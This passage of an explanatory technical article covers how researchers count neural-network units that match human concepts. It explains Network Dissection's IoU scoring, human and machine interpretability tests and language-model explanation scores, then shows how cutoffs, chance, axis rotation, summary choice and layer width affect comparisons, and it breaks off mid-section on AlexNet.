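# How width, depth, model size and training change the share of network units that match human concepts

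## How a unit is matched to a concept and how the matches are counted

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "kitchen", through many simple calculations. The calculations are done in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, often with negative values set to zero. That result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are mostly right.

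Nobody assigns concepts to a network's units, but when researchers collected the images that most strongly activate a particular unit, they often found something they could name, such as table lamps for one unit and bicycle wheels for another. A unit is concept-aligned if its activation matches a named human concept better than a stated cutoff. Researchers have reported that the number of concept-aligned units varies with the width of a network's layers, its depth, its size and how it was trained. Judging these reports requires knowing how the researchers matched units to concepts and what they counted.

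The definition of a unit depends on the layer. In a convolutional layer, the main building block of many image networks, a unit is a channel, which is a small filter that the network applies at every position of the image to produce a grid of activations called the activation map. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a single neuron with one activation per image. In the transformer, the design behind most language models, a unit is a neuron in an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, with one activation per token (a word or piece of a word). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly as any function that turns the network's input into one number, including weighted combinations of neurons.

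### Why anyone counts them

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) hoped that if training splits what a network has learned into nameable factors, one could understand the network by identifying them. This would not work if a unit that responds to snow merely happens to correlate with snow and the network does not use it.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, which they had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They forced units of the last convolutional layer to output zero and measured how well the network still told ski resorts from other scenes. The four units whose removal reduced accuracy most responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, although the training data contained no labels for snow or trees. Removing these four of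 the layer's 512 units lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the twenty most important units lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Units that mattered to many kinds of scene also matched concepts more closely than units that mattered to one or none. These results suggest that the matches in this layer are not accidental.

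### Network Dissection, step by step

Network Dissection scores every unit as if it were a crude detector of each concept on a long list, then keeps the concept the unit detects best. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the method at greater length.

The list comes from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which merges five older collections of labelled images. Its labels fall into six categories: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Bau and colleagues give the total as 1,197 concepts, although the six figures add up to 1,376. They do not explain the difference, which might come from words that occur in more than one category. Most labels apply to individual pixels (textures and scenes cover whole images), and one pixel can carry several. A black pixel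 on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden merges synonyms and keeps only labels with at least ten images. Coverage is still very uneven, with an average of 59,250 sample images per colour and 38 per scene.

The procedure then runs every Broden image through the trained network and does the following for each unit.

1. **Set a cutoff.** Collect the unit's activations at all positions of all images, and find the value T that only the top 0.5% exceed, so that P(activation > T) = 0.005.
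2. **Enlarge the map.** A late layer's activation map may be only a dozen or so positions across, while the labels have the resolution of the image. Bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values, scales the map up. Every pixel at or above T then belongs to the unit's active region.
3. **Compare with each concept.** Measure how far the active region and the concept's labelled region coincide, over the whole dataset.
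4. **Pick a label.** If the best match exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of that concept. If several concepts exceed 0.04, only the highest-scoring one stays.

The measure in the third step is intersection over union, or IoU. For unit k and concept c, with M the active region and L the labelled region in image x,

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where the bars count pixels. The sums run only over images that carry at least one label from the concept's category, because many Broden images have, say, no texture labels at all. An IoU of 1 means that the two regions coincide exactly, and 0 that they never touch.

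Each unit has its own cutoff, so every unit is "active" on the same share of the dataset, however large or small its activations are. The score leaves out the other 99.5% of positions. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small part of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind its lower activations often look quite different. A good IoU therefore describes a unit's highest activations, which may not account for most of its effect.

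Bau, Zhu and colleagues changed two of these settings in 2020. They set the active region to the top 1% of positions and used a computer vision model instead of human annotators to mark 1,825 concepts in the images. They kept the 4% cutoff on IoU, but because of the two changes, counts from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### One unit worked through

In an invented dataset of 10 million pixels, every image has labels of every category. A unit's active region is the top 0.5%, or about 50,000 pixels, and it overlaps three concepts as follows.

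| Concept | Labelled pixels | Overlap with active region | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 60,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.100 |
| wheel | 8,000 | 3,000 | 55,000 | 0.055 |
| road | 400,000 | 15,000 | 435,000 | 0.034 |

The union is the active region plus the labelled region minus their overlap, which would otherwise be counted twice. More of the active region lies on road than on cars, but road covers so much of the dataset that its IoU is below the cutoff. Car and wheel both pass, but the unit is recorded only as a car detector.

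An IoU of 0.10 looks small, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the 0.04 cutoff is surprisingly low, that no justification is given for it, and that even the best example units reach only about 30%. On the project page for the method, Bau, Zhou and colleagues display thirty units from three networks, with IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293. Scores are low partly because the active region has a fixed size, so no unit can score near 1 on a concept that covers much more or much less of the dataset than that region. In the example, a unit that was active on every wheel pixel would still score only 8,000 / 50,000 = 0.16. A unit with a modest IoU can also be a useful detector. One VGG-16 unit matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, yet a simple threshold on its peak activation separated airplanes from other objects, in a different set of images, with 85.6%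 balanced accuracy.

The objection still partly holds for units that barely pass the cutoff. The hypothetical unit needs only about 4,230 of its 50,000 active pixels on cars, less than 9%, to count as a car detector. Bau and colleagues respond that a different cutoff changes how many units qualify but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

### From units to a layer: three summaries

Once each unit has a label or none, there are three common ways to summarize a layer, and they are easy to confuse. For example, a layer might have ten units. Three have "dog" as their best label, with IoUs of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05. Two have "car", at 0.10 and 0.06, and one has "striped", at 0.07. The other four have no IoU above 0.03.

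| Summary | Definition | This layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unique detectors | different concepts that at least one unit matches | 3 (dog, car, striped) |
| Aligned share | concept-aligned units / all units | 6/10 = 60% |
| Unique-detector ratio | unique detectors / all units | 3/10 = 30% |

Zhou and colleagues prefer the first because it better captures the diversity and coverage of the concepts in a layer. Two more dog units would not raise it. They also plot the ratio, which can be mistaken for the share of units that are interpretable. Here the ratio is 30%, but 60% of the units are interpretable. The ratio cannot exceed the aligned share, because every concept needs at least one unit of its own, and the two are equal only when no concept has a second unit.

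In real layers, more than one unit often matches the same concept. In the 2020 study, the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. That makes 93 unique detectors, equal to 18% of the number of units. The share of units aligned with a concept must be higher, since several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", had more than one unit.

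### Do people agree with the labels?

Zhou and colleagues checked the unit labels in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. AlexNet is an early image network with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. In an earlier study, three raters had looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and had written a short phrase for it. Other raters then judged whether the phrase was valid, and units with a valid phrase counted as interpretable. In conv5, 194 of the 256 units met this standard. For each interpretable unit, a further group saw fifteen images with the active patches highlighted and voted yes or no on whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection, and this group did not know which were which.

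At conv5, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human-written ones. The gap was wider at conv1 (37% against 82%), where Broden's colours and textures could not describe much of what the units respond to. The gap also varied by the kind of concept. Within conv5, raters accepted 75% of the method's labels on object units (90% for human phrases) but only 39% on texture units (96%). On scene units, they accepted slightly more of the method's labels (86%) than of the human phrases (81%). Some disagreements were about wording. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

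The check has two gaps. First, it left out the 62 conv5 units for which people had found no valid phrase, so it does not measure how often the method labels such units. Second, raters see only images on which the unit is highly active. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this measures only recall, the fraction of a unit's active cases that fit the description. In their example, a unit is active on cats and dogs but on no other animal. The label "animal" gets a recall of 1, the same as the correct label "pet", because every image that activates the unit shows an animal. The IoU for "animal" is only 0.5, because half of the animals do not activate the unit.

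In this respect, the automatic score is stricter than the human vote that validates it. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics with two sanity checks. The first randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, and the second adds as many false labels as there are true ones. A sound metric should fall in both checks. IoU fell for 93.6% of the tested units in the first and 99.8% in the second, and it was one of five metrics to pass.

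### The two-choice image task and its automated form

Bau and colleagues point out that even with a good metric, a unit scores badly if it responds to something Broden has no label for, however clear the pattern is to a person. The other two measures don't rely on a fixed list of concepts.

One method is to ask people to predict the unit's behaviour. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants two sets of nine reference images, one set that activates a unit strongly and one that activates it least, on opposite sides of the screen. Between the sets were two new images, one from each extreme, and the participant had to pick the one that activates the unit more. About 30 people judged each unit, and the fraction of correct answers is the unit's human interpretability score. Guessing gives a score of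 0.5. The study gathered more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks.

The score measures whether examples let a person tell the images that activate a unit most from those that activate it least. Participants never have to name a concept, so a unit that responds to a swirl with no name can score as high as a dog detector. The test is fairly easy, because someone who has grasped only "some sort of animal" will still pick the dog over the lorry. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the task close to AUC, the probability that a positive example outranks a negative one, and AUC failed their check for labels that are too broad. The score also has no cutoff, and researchers usually report its average over units instead of a count.

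People are slow and expensive, which is why Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, handed the choice to a machine. Their machine interpretability score (MIS) keeps the task and replaces the participant with DreamSim, a model of image similarity whose makers tuned it to human judgements of which pictures look alike. Write E⁺ and E⁻ for the strongly and weakly activating reference images, q⁺ and q⁻ for the two queries, and s(q, E) for the average similarity between a query and a set of references. The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

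p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

The first inner bracket is large when the strong query resembles the strong references more than the weak ones, and the second is the same quantity for the weak query. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and turns 0 into 0.5, so p is at chance level when the two queries resemble the references equally. The constant α sets how fast confidence grows, and the researchers fitted it on 5% of the units with human scores. MIS is the average of p over 20 such tasks for the same unit.

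Averaged over whole networks, MIS correlates with the human score at 0.98. Over individual units the correlation is 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that a simulation estimated was possible, since human scores based on only about 30 answers per unit are noisy. The unit-level correlation is more informative because it depends more on the similarity measure. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with two older measures, it fell to about 0.5 and 0.7, while the correlation across networks stayed just as high.

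The researchers also tested whether MIS could predict human scores for units that no participant had yet seen. They picked the 42 such units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from two image networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and then recruited 236 people to do the task. The human scores correlated with MIS at 0.85. MIS has since been computed for more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The researchers estimate that human testing at that scale would cost over a billion dollars.

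### The explanation score for language models

Language-model neurons have no images to compare, so the usual measure relies on a written description. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) introduced this three-step method.

- **Describe.** A large language model, GPT-4 in their case, receives text excerpts on which the neuron is most active, with the activation of each token, and writes a short description. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), each description drew on five excerpts of 64 tokens.
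- **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the description alone and predicts, token by token, how active the neuron will be on other text.
- **Correlate.** The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a GPT-2 neuron described as "citations", whose simulated activations agreed with the real ones. A score of 1 would mean that the description predicts changes in the neuron's activation perfectly, and a score near 0 that it predicts nothing. The concept can be anything that fits into a sentence, but OpenAI names concepts that people have no words for as one reason a neuron may score low.

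The correlation could in principle be computed over ordinary text, but most neurons are active so rarely that a random sample would seldom include text that activates them. Bills and colleagues therefore also report scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, describe the mixture as five excerpts of each kind and show that it can miss errors in a description. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The test can reveal the error only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001"; otherwise the wrong description can earn a perfect score. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of detecting the error is about half a percent.

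Huang and colleagues then audited 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, which well under 1% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL reach. They wrote test sentences to fit each description and also searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron. Only 64% of the strings that fit the description activated the neuron, and only half of the strings that activated it fitted the description. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, higher explanation scores did not go with more accurate descriptions (the correlation was −0.1). Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the problem to how inputs are sampled. Correlation over uniformly sampled inputs passed both of their sanity checks, whereas the top-and-random version missed about 40% of the cases with false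 extra labels. A high explanation score is better evidence about a neuron's strongest responses than about everything it responds to.

### Units with more than one meaning

A monosemantic unit responds to one concept, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic units are a problem for any method that gives each unit a single label. In Network Dissection, such a unit's active region is split among its concepts, which lowers its IoU with each of them, so the unit may fall below the cutoff even though every concept it responds to has a name. A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units and the features must therefore share units. The features may then be perfectly distinct in the layer as a whole, even though hardly any single unit isolates one of them.

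A layer's units are only one basis, or set of axes, for describing its activations. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's conv5. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, yet the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Training had evidently aligned concepts with units far better than chance would.

However, other directions in a layer can be easier to interpret than its individual units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's most important neurons with its most important principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In a user study, people found the components easier to interpret. Bills and colleagues searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions whose activations could be predicted well from a description. These directions had an average explanation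 score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. A low count of concept-aligned units can therefore mean either that a layer lacks the concepts or that it represents them along directions that don't line up with any single unit.

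## How cutoffs, chance matches and the choice of summary affect a comparison

Two networks can give the same output for every image and still differ fivefold in their number of unique detectors. Rotating AlexNet's conv5, which removed 80% of its unique detectors, produces such a pair. Zhou and colleagues write the network as g(f(x)), where f is the layers up to conv5 and g is the layers above it. If a rotation matrix Q mixes the conv5 units and the upper layers first undo the rotation, the output is g(QᵀQ f(x)) = g(f(x)).

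This version relies on upper layers built to reverse the rotation. To test whether a network could also learn from rotated activations, the researchers froze the lower layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. They then retrained the upper layers from random weights, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 50.3% before retraining, 51.9% after retraining on the original activations and 51.7% after retraining on the rotated ones. The upper layers evidently gain little from having units that match individual concepts.

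The number of detectors fell steadily as the angle of rotation grew. A training method that rotated the axes only partway would therefore cause a moderate drop, which is how the researchers explain the effect of batch normalization. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, most of them objects. The count dropped in both networks, and by more in the Places365 network, which started with more detectors.

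The one-fifth of detectors that survive rotation provide a useful baseline. This is roughly the score of a layer that has the same information but whose units have no special alignment with concepts. It is higher than chance alone would produce, because every rotated unit still mixes features that the network learned in training.

### The sizes of concept that a unit can match

Scores can also differ when the axes stay put, because the matching procedure cannot detect every concept. Let p be the share of pixels on which a unit is active and q the share that a concept covers. Their overlap is at most the smaller of the two, and their union is at least the larger, so

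IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q)

Network Dissection sets p, the share of pixels where a unit counts as active, at 0.005 and requires an IoU above 0.04. If a concept covers a share q of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is q/p when the concept is smaller than the active region and p/q when it is larger. So q must be more than 0.04 × 0.005 = 0.0002 and less than 0.005 / 0.04 = 0.125. Only concepts that cover between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels can have a detector, however good the unit is. The 2020 study sets p at 0.01, which changes this range to between 0.04% and 25%. A colour that covers a fifth of all pixels could therefore have many detectors under the 2020 setting but none under the older one.

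Both p and q are measured on the images that carry labels from the concept's category. Textures cover whole images, so if every texture image has one of the 47 texture labels, the average texture covers 2.1% of those images, but much less of the whole dataset. A unit's p can also differ from its share of the whole dataset, because its cutoff was set on all images. If texture images make up a tenth of the dataset and a unit is active only on them, its p for textures is 5%, and its window runs from 0.2% to 100%.

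Inside the window, the same cutoff is much harder to reach for some concepts than for others. If i is the overlap, the condition i / (p + q − i) > 0.04 can be rearranged to give the fraction of the active region that must lie on the concept:

i / p > (0.04 / 1.04) · (1 + q / p)

The table shows this calculation for p = 0.005. The figure for the average colour follows because Broden labels every pixel with one of eleven colour names.

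| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Fraction of the active region that must lie on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2.1% (average texture) | 0.235 | 20% |
| 9.1% (average colour) | 0.055 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.025 | impossible |

A unit can count as a car detector with less than a tenth of its active region on cars, while a unit with half of its active region on black does not count as a detector for any concept. Two layers with equally selective units will therefore get different counts if one has mostly colour units and the other mostly object units.

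### How far chance can go

Some overlap is to be expected between any two regions. If a unit's activation had nothing to do with a concept, the two would coincide on a share pq of the pixels, and

IoU by chance = pq / (p + q − pq)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by q gives a chance level of p / (1 + p(1 − q)/q). The denominator is never below 1, so the chance level never exceeds p. The cutoff of 0.04 is therefore at least eight times chance at p = 0.005, but the guaranteed minimum falls to four times chance at p = 0.01, the 2020 setting.

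A match at eight times the chance level can still be a coincidence. The formula gives the average chance overlap for one concept, but a unit's label is the best match among 1,197 concepts. The pixels are also not independent. Activation maps are smooth and labels come in connected patches, so one coincidence adds hundreds of overlapping pixels at once.

In the invented dataset of 10 million pixels, the wheel label covers 8,000. An unrelated unit with 50,000 active pixels would overlap about 40 of them by chance, but an IoU of 0.04 requires an overlap of about 2,230. If each pixel were a separate draw, the chance of this would be negligible. But suppose the 8,000 pixels are ten wheels of 800 pixels each, and each wheel has a 0.5% chance of lying entirely inside the active region and otherwise lies outside it. Three wheels inside the region are then enough, and the chance of three or more is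 about 1.5 in 100,000. With a hundred labels this rare and a layer of 2,000 units, about three units would pass by luck. Most of Broden's labels are far more common (the average object label occurs in 491 images), so luck probably adds only a few detectors. But it adds more to layers with more units, so it can distort comparisons between layers of different widths.

A more serious problem is that even a unit with random weights responds to the image. It might respond crudely to brightness, for example, which is related to sky and snow. A comparison therefore needs measurements from an untrained network.

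La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used an extended version of Network Dissection that labels all of a unit's non-zero activations, not only the highest. A clustering algorithm splits these activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and each range gets its own label, a logical formula of up to three concepts such as "black OR blue OR sky". In untrained networks, all five ranges received either a union of colours or a mix of colours and very general concepts, and the same few formulas recurred across units. The researchers call these default labels.

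The chance formula predicts this pattern. For a fixed p, its value rises with q, so a unit unrelated to every concept best matches a very large one, such as a union of colours. Default labels also occur in trained networks. In ResNet-18, which sets negative activations to zero, they made up 93% of the labels for the weakest range and 37% for the next, but there were almost none for the three strongest. In a layer of DenseNet-161 that lets negative values through, they made up 95% of the labels for the middle range, where the activations near zero lie, and 5% at either end. So the strongest activations of trained units differ from those of untrained units.

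A default label can still have a high IoU. The weakest range in ResNet-18 had an average IoU of 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest. Wide ranges cover many pixels, and two unrelated regions that cover a third and a half of the pixels have an IoU of 0.25 by chance. Scores are comparable only at the same p or after a correction for chance. La Rosa and colleagues describe one such correction from earlier work, ImRoU. It subtracts r times the overlap expected from random activation from the actual overlap, then divides by the union. With r = 1, a match at chance level scores about zero.

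The results from untrained networks show what kind of label to distrust, but not how many units would pass the usual test, which uses single concepts and the top 0.5% of activations. There is therefore no standard number of chance matches to subtract, and comparing two architectures requires testing the untrained version of each.

### Moving the cutoffs

Zhou and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same at other IoU cutoffs for the networks they tested, but it could change for other networks. Suppose layer A has ten units with an IoU of 0.05 each, and layer B has five units at 0.12 and five at 0.02. Raising the cutoff from 0.04 to 0.06 reduces the number of aligned units in A from ten to zero, while B still has five.

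Such reversals are plausible because real scores cluster near the cutoff of 0.04. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the original method on networks trained on scenes, the average IoU of a unit's best label was 0.05 for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161 and 0.03 for AlexNet. With ImageNet training, it was 0.04 for ResNet-18 and 0.03 for VGG-16. The standard deviations were 0.02 or 0.03. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, 69% of units would be above the cutoff with an average of 0.05, but only 31% with an average of 0.03. The aligned share would more than double because of a 0.02 difference in overlap, which is too small to notice when looking at the images.

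The other cutoff, which decides how much of a unit's activation counts as active, has a larger effect because it changes the labels. Zhou and colleagues varied the active share for AlexNet's conv5 between 0.25% and 4%. They found fewer objects at shares below the usual 0.5%, and more units that matched colours, textures and large regions at shares above it. One unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses both became detectors of "brown". When La Rosa and colleagues widened the range from the top 0.5% to the top half for 100 units, they also found more colours and fewer objects.

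Part of this shift must come from the size window. At p = 0.005 the window excludes any colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, while at p = 0.05 no colour is too large. La Rosa and colleagues reject size as the full explanation because the average colour region and the average object region have similar areas, yet the two categories move in opposite directions. This argument is weak because the window depends on a concept's share of the whole dataset, not on the area of a single region. Eleven colours divide up every pixel, so the average colour has a far larger share than the average of the 584 objects. Their stronger argument is that equally large slices from the weak and strong ends of the activations produced different mixes of labels, which size cannot explain.

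The weaker activations matter because the network uses them too. La Rosa and colleagues masked one range of activations at a time. Masking any of the four stronger ranges changed between 12% and 14% of the network's predictions, and masking the weakest changed 10%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations, the part that Network Dissection scores, changed 13%.

Oikarinen and Weng set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much accuracy and loss changed on every image. The 0.2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31% and the top half for 77%. The share for the top 0.2% was 0.3% in the first convolutional layer and 2.0% in the last group of layers. A label based on the top 0.2% of images therefore covers about six times as much of a late unit's effect as of an early one's, and this difference is hidden in any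 comparison between layers.

The share of units judged polysemantic also depends on the activation range. Mu and Andreas looked only at the highest activations and judged that 31% of units respond to unrelated concepts. La Rosa and colleagues extended their method to five activation ranges and put the figure at about 85%. They inspected 128 units by eye and warn that such judgements are subjective, but the difference between the two figures is large.

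### Scores without a cutoff

One alternative to choosing an IoU cutoff is to plot the score at every possible cutoff and take the area under the curve. According to *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023), Losch and colleagues introduced such a measure, the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC), so that the result would not depend on one threshold. When the score is the aligned share, the area equals the average of the units' best IoUs. In the example of layers A and B, this average is 0.05 for A and 0.07 for B, so B ranks higher, whereas the usual cutoff of 0.04 puts A first.

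Averaging includes every unit, even those whose best match is a coincidence, and a layer with many weak matches can have the same average as a layer with a few excellent ones. The area also removes only one of the two cutoffs. The other still defines the active region, and with it the size window.

Correlation also needs no activation cutoff, since it uses the activations as they are. Oikarinen and colleagues compared metrics on units whose correct concept is known in advance, mostly final-layer units, which are each trained to represent a particular class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how reliably the correct pairs ranked above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores give about 0. Correlation reached 0.88 and IoU 0.81. The researchers suspect that dividing activations into "active" and "inactive" discards information and that no single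 cutoff suits all units. Final-layer units match single concepts unusually closely, so the gap may be different for units in middle layers.

The same study found that many metrics work well for units that are active on more than a tenth of the inputs but fail for units that are active less often. For a rarely active unit, AUC and plain accuracy barely fall when the description becomes far too broad, because most of the score comes from the many inputs on which the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. A network could therefore look more interpretable on such a metric only because its units are rarely active. The two-choice image task resembles AUC, so the same concern applies to it, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no important relation between how rarely a unit is active and its human interpretability score.

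### Harder versions of the human task

The two-choice task has no IoU cutoff, but researchers must choose its test images. In Zimmermann and colleagues' main experiment, which used test images from the extremes of each unit's activations, people were right about 80% of the time. The researchers then repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50 with the same reference images but less extreme test images, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. The CLIP ResNet-50 has a similar design to ResNet-50 but learned from 400 million captioned images.

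Scores fell sharply at the first step, to the 99th percentile, which is still a high activation because only 10,000 images in a million activate the unit more. They fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. In a second condition, the reference images were synthetic, made by an optimization procedure that adjusts an image until it activates the unit strongly. With these images, people's scores were already close to chance at the 99th percentile.

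The harder task would be unfair if the images that activate a unit most strongly formed a separate group. The researchers checked and found that activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. Even so, the content of the images can change as activation falls. Oikarinen and Weng describe a ResNet-50 unit that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who had seen only its strongest images would do well on the easy task but would have no basis for judging an image of a dog.

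Units that did best on the easy task did not necessarily do well on the harder ones, so the ranking of units depends on the difficulty. It is unknown whether the ranking of networks does too, because only two of the nine networks were tested on the harder versions. The machine interpretability score imitates the easy version, so its rankings may not carry over to the harder ones either.

### One layer, three summaries

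The choice of summary can change which network ranks first, even when every score stays the same. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 2017) gives the number of units that detect objects and the number of different objects they detect for four networks. The shares below divide the number of object-detecting units by the number of units in the last convolutional layer, which is 256 in AlexNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152.

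| Network and training data | Units that detect an object | Unique objects | Aligned share (objects only) | Unique-detector ratio (objects only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 19% | 8.2% |
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 40 | 32% | 15.6% |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 42% | 3.7% |
| ResNet, Places | 774 | 84 | 38% | 4.1% |

The ResNet trained on ImageNet has the highest aligned share, the ResNet trained on Places has the most unique objects, and the AlexNet trained on Places has by far the highest ratio. All three rankings are correct because the summaries measure different things: how likely a random unit is to have a label, how many objects the layer covers, and how little its labels repeat.

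The ratio heavily penalizes large layers, because the number of unique detectors grows more slowly than the number of units. The plain count has the opposite bias, and Zhou and colleagues concede in their longer paper that it may favour large networks. The aligned share is the least sensitive to layer size, but it does not measure variety, so a layer in which every unit detected dogs would score 100%.

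A summary of a whole network also needs a rule for weighting its layers. Convolutional networks usually have more units in later layers, so an average over all units mostly describes the later layers. Zimmermann and colleagues avoided this by drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it, which gives a layer of 64 units the same weight as one of 2,048. However, they drew only from the last layers of each building block in GoogLeNet, and only from the feedforward layers in vision transformers. If units in those layers are easier or harder to interpret than others, that affects the comparison between networks.

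### Map resolution, vocabulary and unused units

Networks differ in how coarse their activation maps are. Each position covers about 2% of the image on a map 7 positions across, and about 0.5% on a map 14 positions across. Enlarging a map smooths its edges but cannot restore detail, so if two units respond to eyes in exactly the same way, the one with the coarser map will overlap less with the labelled eyes.

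Zhou and colleagues also mention that the enlarged map may be a few pixels out of place. If a square s pixels wide is shifted sideways by d pixels, its IoU with the original square is (s − d) / (s + d). A shift of 5 pixels therefore lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.90 for a square 100 pixels wide, and to 0.60 for one 20 pixels wide. This error lowers scores most for small parts, which puts networks with good part detectors at a disadvantage.

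The list of concepts is another source of bias. Broden has no label for some concepts, such as "the corner of a room", and its labels are too broad for others. If beagles made up a thirtieth of all dog pixels, a perfect beagle detector would have an IoU of at most 0.033 with "dog" and get no label. If several narrow dog detectors do pass the cutoff, they count together as one unique concept. Dog detectors are the most common kind in the networks trained on ImageNet, so the count may leave out most of the finer distinctions those networks make between dogs. La Rosa and colleagues repeated their analysis with the Pascal dataset, which has only colours, objects and parts, and found the same general patterns, but the labels of individual units depend on the dataset.

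Finally, some units are hardly ever active. If a unit outputs zero at more than 99.5% of positions, the threshold for its top 0.5% is also zero. If the code counts every pixel at or above this threshold as active, the unit is active everywhere. Its IoU with each concept is then the concept's share of the pixels, so any colour that covers more than 4% of them counts as a match. If the code uses > instead of >=, a unit that is never active has no active region and no label.

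The aligned share also depends on whether dead units are counted. In a layer of 1,000 units with 400 dead and 300 aligned, the aligned share is 30% of all units but 50% of those in use. If a change in training leaves more units dead, the first figure can fall even if the remaining units are unchanged.

### What a fair comparison must pass

- **Equal settings.** Both networks are scored on the same images and concepts, with the same active share and IoU cutoff, and with maps brought to a similar resolution before scoring.
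- **Other cutoffs.** The order of the networks holds over a range of IoU cutoffs and for at least one wider active share.
- **A baseline for each network.** The difference remains after subtracting what an untrained copy of the same architecture scores.
- **Other axes.** Before concluding that a network lacks a concept, the researchers have looked for it along directions that combine several units, and have compared each layer with a rotated version of itself.
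- **All three summaries.** The report gives unique detectors, aligned share and unique-detector ratio, along with the number of units and how many of them are dead.
- **Separate categories.** Objects, parts, textures and colours have their own counts, so that a gain in colour labels cannot pass for a gain in object detectors.
- **More than one difficulty.** Human or machine scores include test images below the extreme of activation.

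## Layer width

Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width in 2017 by widening AlexNet's conv5 from 256 units to 768 and training the network on Places365. They called the test preliminary. The wide layer had many more unique detectors than the standard one, and more detector units in total. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors.

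In their longer paper, Zhou and colleagues added a variant that also tripled the width of conv2, conv3 and conv4. Every convolutional layer gained many unique detectors, and accuracy was about half a point higher than in the standard network. Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons why the number of unique detectors levels off beyond 768 units. AlexNet may have a limited capacity to separate concepts, or only a limited number of separate concepts may help it recognise scenes.

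### What else changed in the wide AlexNets

The wide networks differ from the standard AlexNet in more than width. Standard AlexNet passes the output of conv5 through three fully connected layers, which the researchers removed. In their place they put global average pooling, which reduces each unit's activation map to its average, and a single set of weights from these averages to the scene classes. If a_j is the average activation of unit j, the score for class c is a weighted sum:

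s_c = Σ_j w_cj · a_j

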